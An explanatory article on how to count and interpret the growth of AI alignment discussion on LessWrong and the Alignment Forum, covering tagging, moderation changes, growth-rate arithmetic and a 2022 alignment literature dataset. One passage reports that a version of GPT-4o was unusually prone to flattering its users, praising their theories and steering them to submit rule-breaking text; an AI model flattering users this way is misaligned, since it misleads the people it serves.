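# Growth of AI alignment discussion on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

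## The two forums and how their activity is counted

AI alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems, especially very capable ones, act in line with human values and intentions. It includes mathematical models of agents, experiments on language models and arguments about strategy. Researchers publish some of it as papers, but much of it appears first, or only, as posts on two linked websites, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, part of an FAQ that the site's team revised in August 2021, a forum suits a young field without settled methods because posts appear immediately, many readers can rate them, linking is easy, and newcomers can find the discussion in one place. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs both sites, wrote in a 2024 fundraising post, *(The) Lightcone is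 nothing without its people*, that most of the high-quality alignment research on LessWrong appears nowhere else. The post gives one example, an influential essay by Paul Christiano, but no count. A dedicated journal is also in preparation, as its founders announced in *An Alignment Journal*.

Forum posts are public and dated, so anyone can count them, and people have used these counts to estimate how large and active the alignment field is. But two people counting "AI posts on LessWrong" can get quite different totals, partly because of how the two forums work and partly because of choices they have to make when counting.

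### Two sites, one database

LessWrong is the older and larger site. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, founded it in March 2009, starting with essays from an earlier group blog, Overcoming Bias. According to the EA Forum, a sister site for the effective altruism movement, leading authors began to drift away in about 2013, activity by 2015 was a fraction of its peak, and a full-time team relaunched LessWrong on new software in late 2017. That team became Lightcone Infrastructure in 2021. LessWrong's stated subject is human reasoning, but AI was a topic from the start, since Yudkowsky had also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group on AI risk. According to LessWrong's FAQ, anyone with an account may submit a post on almost any topic, though moderators review a new user's first contribution before it goes live.

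The Alignment Forum is narrower than LessWrong. Raymond Arnold opened a trial version in July 2018 (*Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*), and Habryka announced the official launch on 29 October (*Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*). It replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from around 2015 (EA Forum, *AI Alignment Forum*). The older site had served one school of alignment research, and Arnold wanted researchers from other schools to take part.

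A post can reach the Alignment Forum by three routes. Members can publish there directly, members or administrators can promote a post from LessWrong, and since August 2021 non-members can submit a post on the Alignment Forum itself for review. The 2021 FAQ says that even professional alignment researchers may not qualify for membership, and an administrator explained in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership* that the team accepts almost no applications and sends out invitations instead. The FAQ puts the membership at 50 to 100 people, the same range as in the forum's first FAQ, from October 2018. Yet by 2021 several hundred researchers had contributed about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments, so most contributors must have come in by promotion or review.

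The two sites share a codebase and a database, and every Alignment Forum post is also a LessWrong post, so adding their totals counts each Alignment Forum post twice. This double counting can also distort growth rates. In a hypothetical case where LessWrong's AI posts rise from 100 to 400 a year while the Alignment Forum's stay at 50, the true increase is fourfold, but the added totals rise only threefold, from 150 to 450.

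Both sites can show posts from before their own launch, which complicates activity counts for the early years. When Arnold opened the Alignment Forum, the team copied in some existing LessWrong posts that seemed to fit, and LessWrong holds Yudkowsky's earlier blog essays.

By autumn 2022, AI posts had filled much of LessWrong's front page, and some readers asked why the team did not move them all to the Alignment Forum. Arnold (2022), in *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days*, answered that the team had never meant the Forum to be a complete list of AI content. It was a home for especially good posts, and a site researchers could link to professionally without having to explain the unrelated topics on LessWrong. The number of Alignment Forum posts therefore depends on both how much alignment writing people produce and what share of it the curators promote. A flat count could equally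 mean that the field is not growing or that it is growing while curators promote about as many posts each year as before. A jump after August 2021 might be partly due to the new submission route. LessWrong's AI-tagged posts are a better measure of the volume of discussion, although they have problems too.

### What makes a post an AI post

LessWrong sorts its posts by topic with tags. Six of them are "core tags" for the site's main subjects: Rationality, AI, World Modeling (how the world works), World Optimization (how to improve it at scale), Practical and Community. A later list adds a seventh, Site Meta, for posts about the website. The team tries to apply the core tags to every post, which makes them important for counting. In the discussion under *The Core Tags Beta*, a team member explained that only these tags got full coverage of new posts, because checking each post against dozens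 of narrower tags would take too much work.

As of August 2026, LessWrong's AI tag had 20,017 posts, "AI Risk" had 1,572, "AI Safety" had 99 and "AI Alignment" had 8. The narrow tags include only posts that users chose to label, so their totals don't measure how many posts the site has published on those topics.

Any user can apply a tag to a post, and users then vote on how relevant it is. Votes from users with more karma (the score a person earns from readers' votes) count for more, and the post keeps the tag as long as the total stays positive. According to LessWrong's tagging FAQ, staff can overrule the result. Since January 2023 a language model has applied core tags to new posts, and moderators check that almost every post has at least one, according to *LW Filter Tags (Rationality/World Modeling now promoted in Latest Posts)*.

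Three features of this system affect the totals. The AI tag covers more than alignment. Its 2023 description includes anything on AI and machine learning, including governance and forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, although the tag was originally named "AI Alignment". Posts can also carry more than one core tag, so the tag totals add up to more than the number of posts. Finally, old posts may be tagged less completely. According to the tagging FAQ, the aim is to apply core tags across the whole site, but volunteers needn't worry about adding them to old posts they come across. If early AI posts lack the tag more often than recent ones, counts of tagged posts will be too low in the early years and will overstate growth.

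### Which posts to include

Many counts exclude posts below some karma score, to keep out spam and writing that readers thought poor, but the cut-offs differ. The graph in the January 2023 announcement includes every post with zero karma or more. *Data Analysis of LW* (2019), by LessWrong's own analyst, leaves out questions and posts with two or fewer upvotes. The same cut-off can also be stricter in one year than in another. Strong votes and the votes of high-karma users move a score by several points, and scores rose generally when the relaunched site introduced a new voting system. In a reply to *History of LessWrong*, a 2018 set of charts, a member of the LessWrong team attributed most of that rise to inflation. A minimum of 20 karma, for example, would let through more posts after the change even if the writing had stayed the same.

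Several kinds of post need a decision:

- **Meetup announcements.** The tagging FAQ advises users almost never to tag events, so these barely touch the AI count. They do enlarge the site's total, and including them lowers AI's share of it. The 2019 analysis kept them in.
- **Linkposts and questions.** A linkpost points to something published elsewhere, perhaps a paper that another count has already included. Post records have separate fields for an outside link and for questions, so an analyst can remove either.
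- **Short posts.** The median post on the old LessWrong ran to about 500 words, and on the relaunched site to about 1,000, according to the 2019 analysis. One post is not a constant amount of writing, and a comparison across 2017 understates how much text people were producing later. Notes on a user's "Shortform" page, meanwhile, enter the record as comments.
- **Rejected submissions.** By May 2023 the moderators had begun to turn away some first posts and list them in public, as *[New] Rejected Content Section* describes.

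The change in moderation in spring 2023 creates a break in the series. Moderators had often let a weak first post through and left readers to vote it down, so it counted as a published post with negative karma. Under the new process, the same text never appears on the main site. A count of published posts therefore reflects a stricter filter after the change, and a cut-off at zero karma removes part of the difference. In a notice on one rejected text, LessWrong's moderators say that they receive many AI essays every day and that they decline machine-written text from new users in particular. Rejected texts keep public pages, so a program that collects posts can include them by mistake. The rule for established users is milder. According to the EA Forum's staff, a newer LessWrong policy requires AI-written passages to be in labelled sections.

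### Where the data come from

LessWrong's staff can query the full database, which is closed to the public because it holds private information about users. Outsiders use the site's programming interface, which lets a program request lists of posts and comments. *GraphQL tutorial for LessWrong and Effective Altruism Forum* describes the main pitfall, which is that a request meant to return all posts may return a filtered set. Each list request uses a "view", a preset rule for filtering and sorting, and the site applies a default view if the user doesn't name one. According to LessWrong's documentation, a newer reading interface returns at most 100 items per list, so a single request cannot yield a yearly total.

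A third source is GreaterWrong, a volunteer-run alternative viewer for LessWrong's data. The 2018 charts came from one of its maintainers, and the LessWrong team noticed at once that its own charts looked somewhat different. The team had removed posts marked as spam, the maintainer's data included posts from 2008, and one set of charts used weekly totals while the other used monthly totals. Nobody in the exchange fully explained the gap. Such differences matter little within one series, but they can invalidate a comparison that takes its first year from one source and its last year from another.

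### Counting people

"Users" can mean at least five groups: visitors, who load a page; logged-in users, whom the site can recognise; voters; commenters; and authors, who publish posts. In autumn 2024 a reply to *Does someone have a guesstimate of the ratio of lurkers to posters* put a typical week at around 40,000 logged-out visitors, 4,000 logged-in users and 400 commenters. A count of "active users" therefore needs to specify both the action and the period. Weekly totals cannot be added together to get a monthly total, because many of the same people return each week.

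The measures can also move in different directions, so whether LessWrong had recovered after its relaunch depended on the measure used. The 2019 analysis found that more new users were voting each month than at any earlier time and that the number of people writing posts had recovered to about three quarters of its old level, but that commenting was still far below its old level.

Each measure has faults. The site logged everyone out in March 2018, and people who only read had no need to log in again, so the number of logged-in viewers fell even though those readers may not have left. Counting accounts can count the same person twice. The analyst believed that many old users had opened new accounts at the relaunch, and one writer pointed out that he appeared twice in the 2018 chart of most prolific authors. Traffic figures depend on the unit used. *LessWrong analytics (February 2009 to January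 2017)* (2017) reports 52.2 million pageviews for that period but only 19.7 million sessions, because one visit can include several pages. Authors and commenters are the safest groups to count from outside because their activity is public, but counting only them leaves out nearly all readers.

### Growth rates

To compare growth over periods of different length, analysts convert it to an annual rate, the constant yearly change that would lead from the first count to the last:

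annual growth rate = (last / first)^(1/years) − 1

Here "years" is the number of steps between the two counts, so 2017 to 2021 is four years and not five. The doubling time is how long a quantity growing at that rate takes to double:

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + annual growth rate)

Take an invented forum that published 200 posts in 2016, had a bad year with 100 in 2017, and reached 1,600 in 2021.

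| First year | Last / first | Years | Annual growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 8 | 5 | 52% | 1.7 years |
| 2017 | 16 | 4 | 100% | 1.0 year |

Both rows cover the same forum and end in the same year. Starting one year later, at the low point, nearly doubles the growth rate because the formula uses only the first and last counts. LessWrong had a similar low point before its relaunch, so a series that begins there includes the site's recovery as well as any growth in alignment work.

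An incomplete first year can also inflate apparent growth. The Alignment Forum opened in July 2018. A site that opens mid-year and publishes at a steady rate of 100 posts a year will have about 50 posts in its first calendar year and 100 in its second, an apparent growth rate of 100% even though its posting rate did not change.

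## Yearly activity on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

Every year LessWrong's users vote on the best posts of an earlier year, and the LessWrong team announces how many posts were published that year. The total was 5,330 for 2022. It rose by 18% to 6,264 for 2023, according to *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, and then fell by 23% to 4,826 for 2024. Figures for other years are less complete, and a dash in the table marks a missing figure.

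| Year | Posts on LessWrong | Change | Other figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | – | No core tag on more than 30% of posts |
| 2022 | 5,330 | – | AI posts jump from April |
| 2023 | 6,264 | +18% | Many activity measures peak |
| 2024 | 4,826 | −23% | In autumn, about 4,000 logged-in users and 400 commenters a week |
| 2025 | – | – | 4.2 million users and 22 million page views; 748 posts in November |
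| 2026 | – | – | 20,017 posts under the AI tag by August, all years together |

The totals arrive late because the reviews run a year behind. Raymond Arnold, who posts as Raemon, opened the review of 2023 posts on 4 December 2024 (Raemon, 2024, *The 2023 LessWrong Review*). According to LessWrong, nominations usually take two weeks, written reviews four weeks and the final vote two weeks. The total for 2025 should come with the review due around December 2026, and the total for 2026 a year after that.

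These totals cover the whole site, including Alignment Forum posts. The announcements don't give separate numbers for those posts, or for AI-tagged posts or comments. Anyone who wants a yearly series for the Alignment Forum has to compile it from the site's data.

The number of posts fell by almost a quarter in 2024, but other measures of activity fell less or rose. Users nominated 662 posts from 2023 and 671 from 2024, so the nominated share rose from 10.6% to 13.9%. The number of people who wrote reviews fell from 100 to 94, and the number who voted fell from 408 to 363. Perhaps the decline was mostly in posts that few readers would have missed. But nominators may also pick about the same number each year however many posts there are, in which case nominations are a poor measure of quality.

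Moderation is another possible cause. Moderators began filtering first posts more strictly in spring 2023, so 2024 was the first full year of the stricter filter. Some of the 23% fall could therefore be text that moderators rejected but would have accepted before.

### From the first peak to the relaunch and after

Activity on LessWrong first peaked and then declined before the site's 2017 relaunch. One long-time user later recalled seeing hundreds of comments a day during the peak and writing a program to keep up with them.

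According to *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, activity grew four to five times on almost every measure between 2017 and 2024 and reached about twice the old site's peak. Growth averaged 22% to 26% a year from the 2017 low, but less than 7% a year from the old peak, which was more than a decade earlier. Neither rate is specific to AI.

Commenting may have recovered less than other kinds of activity. The site received about 1,000 to 2,000 comments a week in autumn 2024, or 140 to 290 a day. That is hardly more than the "hundreds" a day that one user remembers from the early years, though one person's memory is weak evidence.

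The fundraising post also says the site has gained roughly 30,000 posts, 100,000 comments, 20 million unique users and 70 million visits to posts since 2017. The comment figure is hard to reconcile with the weekly rate. At 1,000 to 2,000 comments a week, the site would gain 100,000 in only one to two years, so the figure can't be the total for the period, and dividing it by seven would not give a usable yearly count.

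### The jump in AI posts in 2022

In 2021, none of LessWrong's core tags covered more than 30% of posts. From April 2022, the number of AI posts rose steeply while most other topics stayed level, as Arnold showed in *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days*. Arnold graphed the monthly counts for each tag but didn't include a table, so the size of the increase is known only roughly.

The number of posts on other topics held steady, so AI's share rose because there were more AI posts. The share also understates the growth in AI posts. For example, if 30 of every 100 posts are about AI and the number of other posts stays at 70, AI posts must more than double, to 70, to make up half of the total (ignoring posts with two tags).

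Arnold offered two explanations, the first of which was alarm. In April 2022 Yudkowsky published *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*, which was deeply pessimistic about humanity's chances of surviving advanced AI. He followed it with *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which listed reasons to expect alignment to fail. At about the same time, Google announced PaLM, a large language model, and OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes images from written descriptions. Arnold had the impression that many readers suddenly saw the danger as real and wrote posts to work out what they thought.

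The second explanation was that new people had started to work on AI safety full time through programmes such as SERI MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced alignment researchers, and Refine, a smaller incubator for new research ideas.

The first explanation has some support. *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* quotes the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who would not have been surprised if most people who entered the field between April 2022 and April 2023 did so mainly because of the "Death With Dignity" post. This was a guess based on occasional conversations with newcomers, so it reflects people who were already talking to alignment researchers. Monthly post counts can't separate the post's effect from the effects of PaLM and DALL-E 2, because all three appeared in the same month.

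The two explanations would affect later growth differently. Someone who writes one post out of worry and returns to another job adds only to the 2022 count, while a new full-time researcher may keep publishing for years. To tell the explanations apart, an analyst would need to count how many people who first wrote about AI in 2022 were still writing about it in 2023 and 2024.

### Crowding out

Arnold thought the large number of AI posts might be fine if AI was the most important problem in the world. But he and a colleague, Ruby, were uneasy, and even some people deep in alignment research had written to say that something about it felt bad. One concern was that LessWrong had benefited from varied people thinking about varied subjects, and that newcomers with other interests might see only AI and leave, a loss that would take time to show. The other was that AI work itself might suffer.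 Arnold believed that the site's advantage in alignment came from its culture of careful reasoning, which would weaken if nobody wrote about reasoning any more, though he knew one prominent AI researcher who disagreed.

In response, the team made a short selection of Yudkowsky's early essays for newcomers, rotated older series of posts on the front page, and limited random picks from the archive to posts on rationality and world modelling. It also paid a writer to turn a handbook from the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs reasoning workshops, into a month of posts, so the team was partly responsible for the steady number of non-AI posts in 2022.

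One commenter wrote that there was too much AI content to keep up with, so they read almost none of it and visited less often. Their main complaint was that posts rarely cited earlier work, which made it hard to tell a new idea from a reinvented one. They proposed a norm that AI posts should say what they build on, which they expected would lead to fewer and better posts. If they were right about the repetition, some of the 2022 jump came from several people writing about the same ideas.

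Another reader, who had no technical background, found the AI posts so distressing that they had hidden the whole tag and were close to blocking the site. They still came across passing mentions of AI and untagged AI posts, so the tag was missing some AI content when the AI count was rising fastest. In contrast, one user who had been on the site since the beginning said they were there almost entirely for the AI discussion.

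AI made up a smaller share of readers' favourite posts than of new posts. Four of the ten posts that voters ranked highest for 2023 have titles plainly about AI, and the rest include essays on social taboos, gene editing and how far to trust one's own results. Still, in a later discussion of the rankings, one user complained that AI had been the main topic since 2022 and had changed who read the site. The user suggested separate lists for AI and everything else.

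### The 2023 peak

Many of LessWrong's activity measures, including the total number of posts, peaked in 2023. *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* attributes this largely to the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, *A List of Lethalities*, and Yudkowsky's March 2023 *TIME* article calling for a halt to advanced AI development. The post described the spike as over by late 2024.

It also attributes some of the later decline to the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major funder of effective altruism. Lightcone believed the collapse had reduced activity across sites connected to that movement, though less on LessWrong than on most. But FTX failed in November 2022, before LessWrong's busiest year, so the collapse can explain the fall in 2024 only if its effects were slow or the excitement about ChatGPT hid them for a while.

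### Readers and commenters

The weekly figures for autumn 2024 work out at about 100 logged-out visitors, and ten logged-in users, for every person who wrote a comment.

Yearly figures are far larger than weekly ones. Lightcone counted 4.2 million unique users in 2025, almost twice as many as in previous years, which implies a little over 2 million in 2024. In autumn 2024 the site had about 44,000 visitors a week, logged in or not, which would total about 2.3 million over a year if nobody ever came back. Most people in the yearly figure must therefore have visited in only one week of the year, unless the two counts come from tools that identify visitors differently. One person with a phone and a laptop can also be counted twice. The yearly figure is a fair measure of the site's reach, but the number of regular readers is much closer to the weekly figure.

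### Why 2025 is hard to read

LessWrong had a record number of users in 2025. It also had 22 million page views, more than three times the old site's average of about 6.5 million a year. Sessions and page views grew by about 65% over the previous year, more slowly than the number of users, so the average user visited less often and read fewer pages.

Chatbots sent some of the new visitors. Lightcone's impression was that language models were directing hundreds to thousands of people a day to LessWrong as a good place to talk about AI. At 1,000 a day, that would be 365,000 a year, or about 9% of the 4.2 million visitors. AI 2027, a widely read scenario about the near future of AI, probably drew attention to the subject too. Lightcone designed the AI 2027 website, which had about 5 million users in 2025, counted separately from LessWrong's.

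The amount of new content submitted to LessWrong more than tripled in 2025, but this is a poor measure of growth in alignment discussion because much of the new text was AI-written and broke the site's rules. Rejections rose sharply in March, which Lightcone blamed on a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that was unusually prone to flattering its users. A chatbot that praises a user's theory of consciousness or alignment and recommends a forum for it can lead them to submit something they would never have written alone.

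Published posts can grow much more slowly than submissions when moderators reject a larger share. Suppose moderators reject 20 of 100 submissions in one month, and 200 of 300 a year later. Submissions have tripled, but published posts have grown by only a quarter, from 80 to 100. Lightcone showed its real monthly rejections as a chart without numbers, so nobody can do the same subtraction for 2025 from the published figures.

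LessWrong had 748 published posts in November 2025, an unusual month because Lightcone was hosting Inkhaven, a residency at its Berkeley campus where 41 writers paid to spend the month publishing a blog post every day. Inkhaven authors wrote 212 of the LessWrong posts, or 28%. If all 41 had posted there daily, they would have written 1,230, so most of their posts must have gone elsewhere.

Without the Inkhaven posts, November had 536 posts, about a third more than the 2024 average of 402 a month. That suggests real growth, though far less than a tripling. However, this is only one month, and Halfhaven, an online writing challenge inspired by Inkhaven, may have added posts from other users that autumn.

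Inkhaven's posts averaged 50 karma, against 27.8 for other posts, and took 11 of the top 20 places that month, so a minimum karma score would not remove them from a count. One user praised the residency for bringing back a wider range of subjects. If that impression is right, Inkhaven raised the total number of posts while lowering the share about AI, and an analyst comparing November with September could mistake the residency's effect for a loss of interest in AI.

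### The rules on AI-written text

*Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, from March 2025, set the site's first detailed rules for text written with large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots. First-time writers could not use any AI-written text. Established users could use AI as an assistant if they added significant value, vouched for everything they posted and avoided the typical chatbot style. As a rough guide, they were to spend at least one minute on every 50 words. AI text in a labelled, collapsible section was exempt, as long as the post made sense without it.

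The rules also required a human account to be the main author of anything an AI agent helped write, so author counts are still meant to be counts of people. The only exception was for an agent that had good reason to think its little-known information would greatly improve humanity's future.

According to *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, which replaced most of these rules in 2026, the ban on chatbot style had in practice been a ban on AI writing. Moderators applied it fairly consistently to new users but very inconsistently to established ones. Published posts from 2025 may therefore include AI-written text from established authors that the site would have refused from a newcomer. Most rejections were automated, and one user who searched the public moderation page found only about a dozen rejections for AI writing in six months that a moderator had made by hand.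 In the discussion under the 2025 policy, one participant warned that AI submissions had become much harder to tell from human ones within a month or two.

The 2026 policy requires authors to put AI text in a marked block that names the model. AI text includes anything an AI wrote and a person edited, or a person wrote and an AI substantially revised. Light AI editing, research help and computer code don't need a block. The site's detection software now checks established users' posts too, and automatically rejects any that score above a threshold for AI text outside the blocks. The team lowered that threshold at the same time. The count of published posts therefore has a second break in 2026, after the one in spring 2023, and this one affects regular authors as well as newcomers.

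Some of those authors objected. Neel Nanda, a well-known researcher who studies the inner workings of AI models, dictates rough drafts, has an AI turn them into prose in his own style, then edits the result. As he read the new rules, several of his most popular posts would have needed the AI label, which he expected readers to take as a sign of low quality. He said he would have broken the rule or published on a personal blog, perhaps with a link from LessWrong. The moderators answered that lightly edited dictation was fine and that their detector had scored all four posts he listed at zero. They also offered to check doubtful cases before publication, but added that even high-karma users often misjudged how much of a text was still their own. If researchers move such posts to their own blogs, LessWrong's post count will fall even though they are writing as much as before.

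## The 2022 alignment literature dataset and its analysis

LessWrong's published totals don't count the Alignment Forum separately, but in 2022 a team of five collected the Forum's posts, along with papers and other alignment writing, and plotted them by year. *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) describes the collection and uses it to estimate how fast the field was growing and what it consisted of. The preprint server arXiv lists the same paper as *Researching Alignment Research*.

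The project came out of AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams work on AI safety. Its main purpose was to help newcomers navigate alignment ideas, which were scattered across papers, forum posts, talks and privately shared notes. Earlier catalogues missed some sources, went out of date or were hard for programs to read. The team also used the data to build prototypes of a search engine, a summariser and an interactive map.

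### What the team collected

| Source | Items | Use in the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Forum posts | 2,138 | Growth and clusters |
| arXiv papers collected by hand | 707 | Growth and clusters |
| Blogs and personal websites | 1,326 | None |
| Wiki entries | 582 | None |
| Transcripts of talks and interviews | 494 | None |
| Newsletter summaries | 420 | None |
| Reports and papers from outside arXiv | 372 | None |
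| Books | 23 | None |
| LessWrong posts | about 28,250 | Baseline |
| arXiv papers that the 707 cite | 1,679 | Baseline for the classifier |
| arXiv papers on quantum physics | 1,000 | Test of the classifier |
| arXiv papers that the classifier picked | 4,621 | Added afterwards |

The whole collection contains 53.6 million words. The first eight rows, which Kirchner and colleagues treated as alignment research, contain 6,062 items, and 47% of these come from the two sources in the growth analysis. They thought that using only these two sources was unlikely to cause a strong bias, because authors often repost or announce blog posts and reports on the Forum.

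The inclusion rules differed by source. The team took forum posts from the GreaterWrong viewer and removed only those tagged as events. For blogs, it judged each site as a whole and kept every post from the relevant ones. As a result, 278 posts from Qualia Computing, a blog mostly about consciousness, counted as alignment research. The rule for arXiv papers was much stricter. The team started from the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, which Riedel and Deibel published in 2020 ("TAI" is transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world profoundly). It added papers from two other reading lists, a newsletter and its own searches, and left out anything it didn't consider alignment research.

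### From under 20 articles a year to over 400

The main finding was that annual output rose at least twentyfold, from fewer than 20 articles in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022, but there are problems with both the 2017 and 2022 figures.

The Alignment Forum opened in July 2018, so the count for 2017 depends on which older posts the site's team copied in. The count probably also excludes papers. Riedel and Deibel found about 360 formally published works from 2016 to 2020 by organisations with a safety focus, an average of 72 a year, which is hard to reconcile with fewer than 20 for the whole field. A series starting in 2019, the Forum's first full year, would avoid the problem, but Kirchner and colleagues presented their yearly counts only as a graph.

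The forum data behind the analysis end on 21 March 2022, just 80 days into the year. (The published dataset runs to 4 June.) The figure of 400 is thus more likely to be the count for 2021, or a yearly pace, than a count of 2022 posts. The choice makes a large difference to the annual growth rate, here worked out from a first count of 20 in 2017:

| Treatment of the last year | Last count | Years | Annual growth rate | Doubling time |
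|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 is the total for 2021 | 400 | 4 | 111% | 11 months |
| 400 is the total for 2022 | 400 | 5 | 82% | 14 months |
| 2022 stops on 21 March, at a steady pace of 400 a year | 88 | 5 | 34% | 2.3 years |

The last row treats 2022 as a complete year, which is an easy mistake to make. The first two rows are low estimates because 20 is an upper limit and 400 is a lower limit. If the Forum had only 10 posts from 2017, growth to 2021 would be 151% a year instead of 111%.

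The graph also showed the number of arXiv papers falling sharply after 2019 while forum posts kept rising. The team suspected that gaps in its data explained the drop. In the comments on *A descriptive not prescriptive overview of current AI*, the LessWrong post that announced the dataset, one of the authors explained that many of the reading lists they had used dated from 2020 or earlier and had not been updated with new papers.

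That is probably most of the answer, but one of those lists had already shown a decline. Riedel and Deibel found fewer technical safety papers in 2020 than in 2019, across many organisations including DeepMind and OpenAI, while work on governance and forecasting did not fall. They couldn't explain the decline. Recent papers were harder to find, because organisations had not yet listed them and review articles can cite only what already exists. But their database gave a preprint a new date when a journal published it, which should have raised the count for 2020. They also considered the pandemic and a move from papers to blog posts as possible causes. If researchers did move to blog posts, some of the Alignment Forum's growth was work that would earlier have appeared as papers.

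### How the team sorted the literature into five clusters

Kirchner and colleagues next grouped the forum posts and hand-collected papers by content, without fixing the categories in advance:

1. They joined each item's title to its abstract. Many forum posts have no abstract, so the first two to five paragraphs took its place.
2. They ran the text through SPECTER, a language model for scientific papers from the Allen Institute for AI. It converts each text into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, and texts on similar subjects get similar numbers.
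3. They applied k-means, a standard grouping method, to the embeddings. The analyst chooses the number of groups, k. The program places k centre points, assigns every item to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its items, and repeats until the groups settle.
4. They tried different values of k and chose five, roughly the point after which extra groups brought the items little closer to their centres.
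5. They used UMAP, a method that compresses long lists of numbers while trying to keep similar items close together, to draw the result as a flat map.

The team ran k-means on all 768 dimensions, not on the two-dimensional map. An author clarified this after a reader of the announcement thought the team had clustered the points on the map and might have lost information. The author added that the clusters overlap slightly on the map, which could not happen if k-means had used only those two dimensions.

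The team named the clusters after looking at their most prolific authors and skimming the articles.

| Cluster | Items | Subject | Most prolific authors (articles) | Mainly on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alignment | 567 | Systems that act in an environment | Sergey Levine (55), Pieter Abbeel (34), Anca Dragan (29) | arXiv |
| Alignment foundations | 988 | Basic concepts and formal theory | Stuart Armstrong (154), Scott Garrabrant (95), Abram Demski (94) | Alignment Forum |
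| Tool alignment | 593 | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | Jacob Steinhardt (20), Dan Hendrycks (17), Evan Hubinger (14) | arXiv |
| AI governance | 383 | Politics, economics and ethics of advanced AI | Daniel Kokotajlo (21), Allan Dafoe (19), Gordon Worley (11) | Alignment Forum |
| Value alignment | 670 | Learning human preferences and acting on them | Stuart Armstrong (54), Steven Byrnes (32), Paul Christiano (29) | Alignment Forum |

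The cluster sizes add up to 3,201, which is 356 more than the 2,845 items in the two sources. The difference is unexplained. The analysis used an earlier cut-off, March rather than June, but that should have made its total smaller. One author mentioned that the team's working list of arXiv papers contained duplicates, which the software removed during extraction. Duplicates left in the clustered data could explain such a difference, but nobody has confirmed this.

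The split between theory on the Forum and applied work on arXiv matches how people in the field describe it, but it may also be partly a result of the method. Paper abstracts and the openings of forum posts differ in style as well as subject, so an embedding that picks up style would put them in different clusters even when they discuss the same problem. Papers and posts did tend to occupy different parts of the map. The team acknowledged that the number of clusters was also partly a matter of judgement.

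### How unevenly authors contribute

Most authors in the data had written fewer than five articles, while six had written more than 60. The imbalance was greatest in alignment foundations, where the five most prolific authors wrote at most 444 of the 988 articles, or 45%. In tool alignment, the top five wrote at most 13%. Both figures are upper limits because an article co-written by two of the five counts twice. Armstrong wrote at least 239 articles across four clusters, more than 7% of all the articles the team clustered.

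To compare whole clusters, Kirchner and colleagues used the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality best known from statistics on income:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here n is the number of authors, xᵢ is the number of articles by author i, and x̄ is the average per author. The numerator adds up the differences between all pairs of authors, counting each pair twice. The coefficient is 0 when everyone has written the same amount and approaches 1 when one person in a large group has written everything.

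If three authors have 1, 1 and 4 articles, the average is 2. The two authors with one article each differ by 0, and each differs from the third by 3. The differences add up to 6, or 12 when each pair is counted in both orders. The denominator is 2 × 3² × 2 = 36, so G = 12/36, or one third.

Alignment foundations had the highest coefficient of the five clusters. In such a cluster, the yearly total can rise noticeably without any newcomers if a few people start posting more often, and it can fall if one prolific author stops posting.

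### The classifier and its 4,621 papers

To fill the gap in recent arXiv papers, the team trained a program to recognise alignment research. It used logistic regression, which multiplies each of the 768 numbers in an embedding by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The positive examples were the 707 hand-collected papers, and the negative examples were the 1,679 other papers that those 707 cited. The team trained the program on 80% of the examples and tested it on the rest.

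The program scored an AUC of 0.75, which means that a randomly chosen alignment paper gets a higher score than a randomly chosen cited paper three times out of four. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. Kirchner and colleagues called this good performance. The program also reliably rejected papers on quantum physics and accepted Alignment Forum posts, but neither test is very demanding, since quantum physics is far from AI of any kind.

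The team then scored every paper in cs.AI, arXiv's section for artificial intelligence, and added those that scored above 75%. It chose the cut-off by looking at the scores of Alignment Forum posts and reading some of the papers. This added 4,621 papers, more than six times as many as the team had collected by hand. With them included, the number of arXiv papers rose about as fast as the number of forum posts and no longer fell after 2019.

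It is unknown how many of the 4,621 papers are about alignment, and many may not be, because alignment papers are rare in cs.AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the section holds 100,000 papers, of which 2,000 are about alignment. A classifier that accepts 60% of the alignment papers and rejects 96% of the others would select 1,200 alignment papers and 3,920 others, so fewer than a quarter of its selections would be correct.

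The real error rate may be lower than the test suggests. The negative examples were papers that alignment researchers had cited, so they were closer to alignment, and harder to tell apart from it, than a typical cs.AI paper. If the hypothetical classifier wrongly accepted 1% of other papers instead of 4%, 55% of its selections would be correct. Someone would need to read a random sample of the 4,621 papers and count the mistakes to find out.

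Even people can find it hard to tell whether a work is TAI safety research. *RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021), a set of practical text-sorting tasks, includes this as a task, based on Riedel and Deibel's database. Crowd workers had an F1 score of 0.609, and GPT-3, a leading language model of the time, had 0.656. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed items and false alarms. Always giving the more common answer scored 0.344. The crowd workers weren't experts, so this doesn't show that alignment researchers would disagree with one another. But Riedel and Deibel, who knew the field, also set aside papers they found ambiguous and asked readers for help with them.

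The team redrew the map with the new papers included to check whether they disrupted its five clusters. The original clusters stayed in distinct regions, and the new papers filled some of the space between alignment foundations and agent alignment. The team did not run k-means again, and an author agreed that the clusters might look slightly different if it had.

### Growth in alignment or growth in AI

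False positives affect the growth curve as well as the total. If the classifier wrongly accepts a fixed share of ordinary AI papers, it will accept more of them each year as cs.AI expands. In another invented example, cs.AI grows from 10,000 to 20,000 papers a year while the number of alignment papers stays at 200. At the same 60% and 4% rates as before, the classifier would pick 512 papers in the first year and 912 in the second, an increase of 78%.

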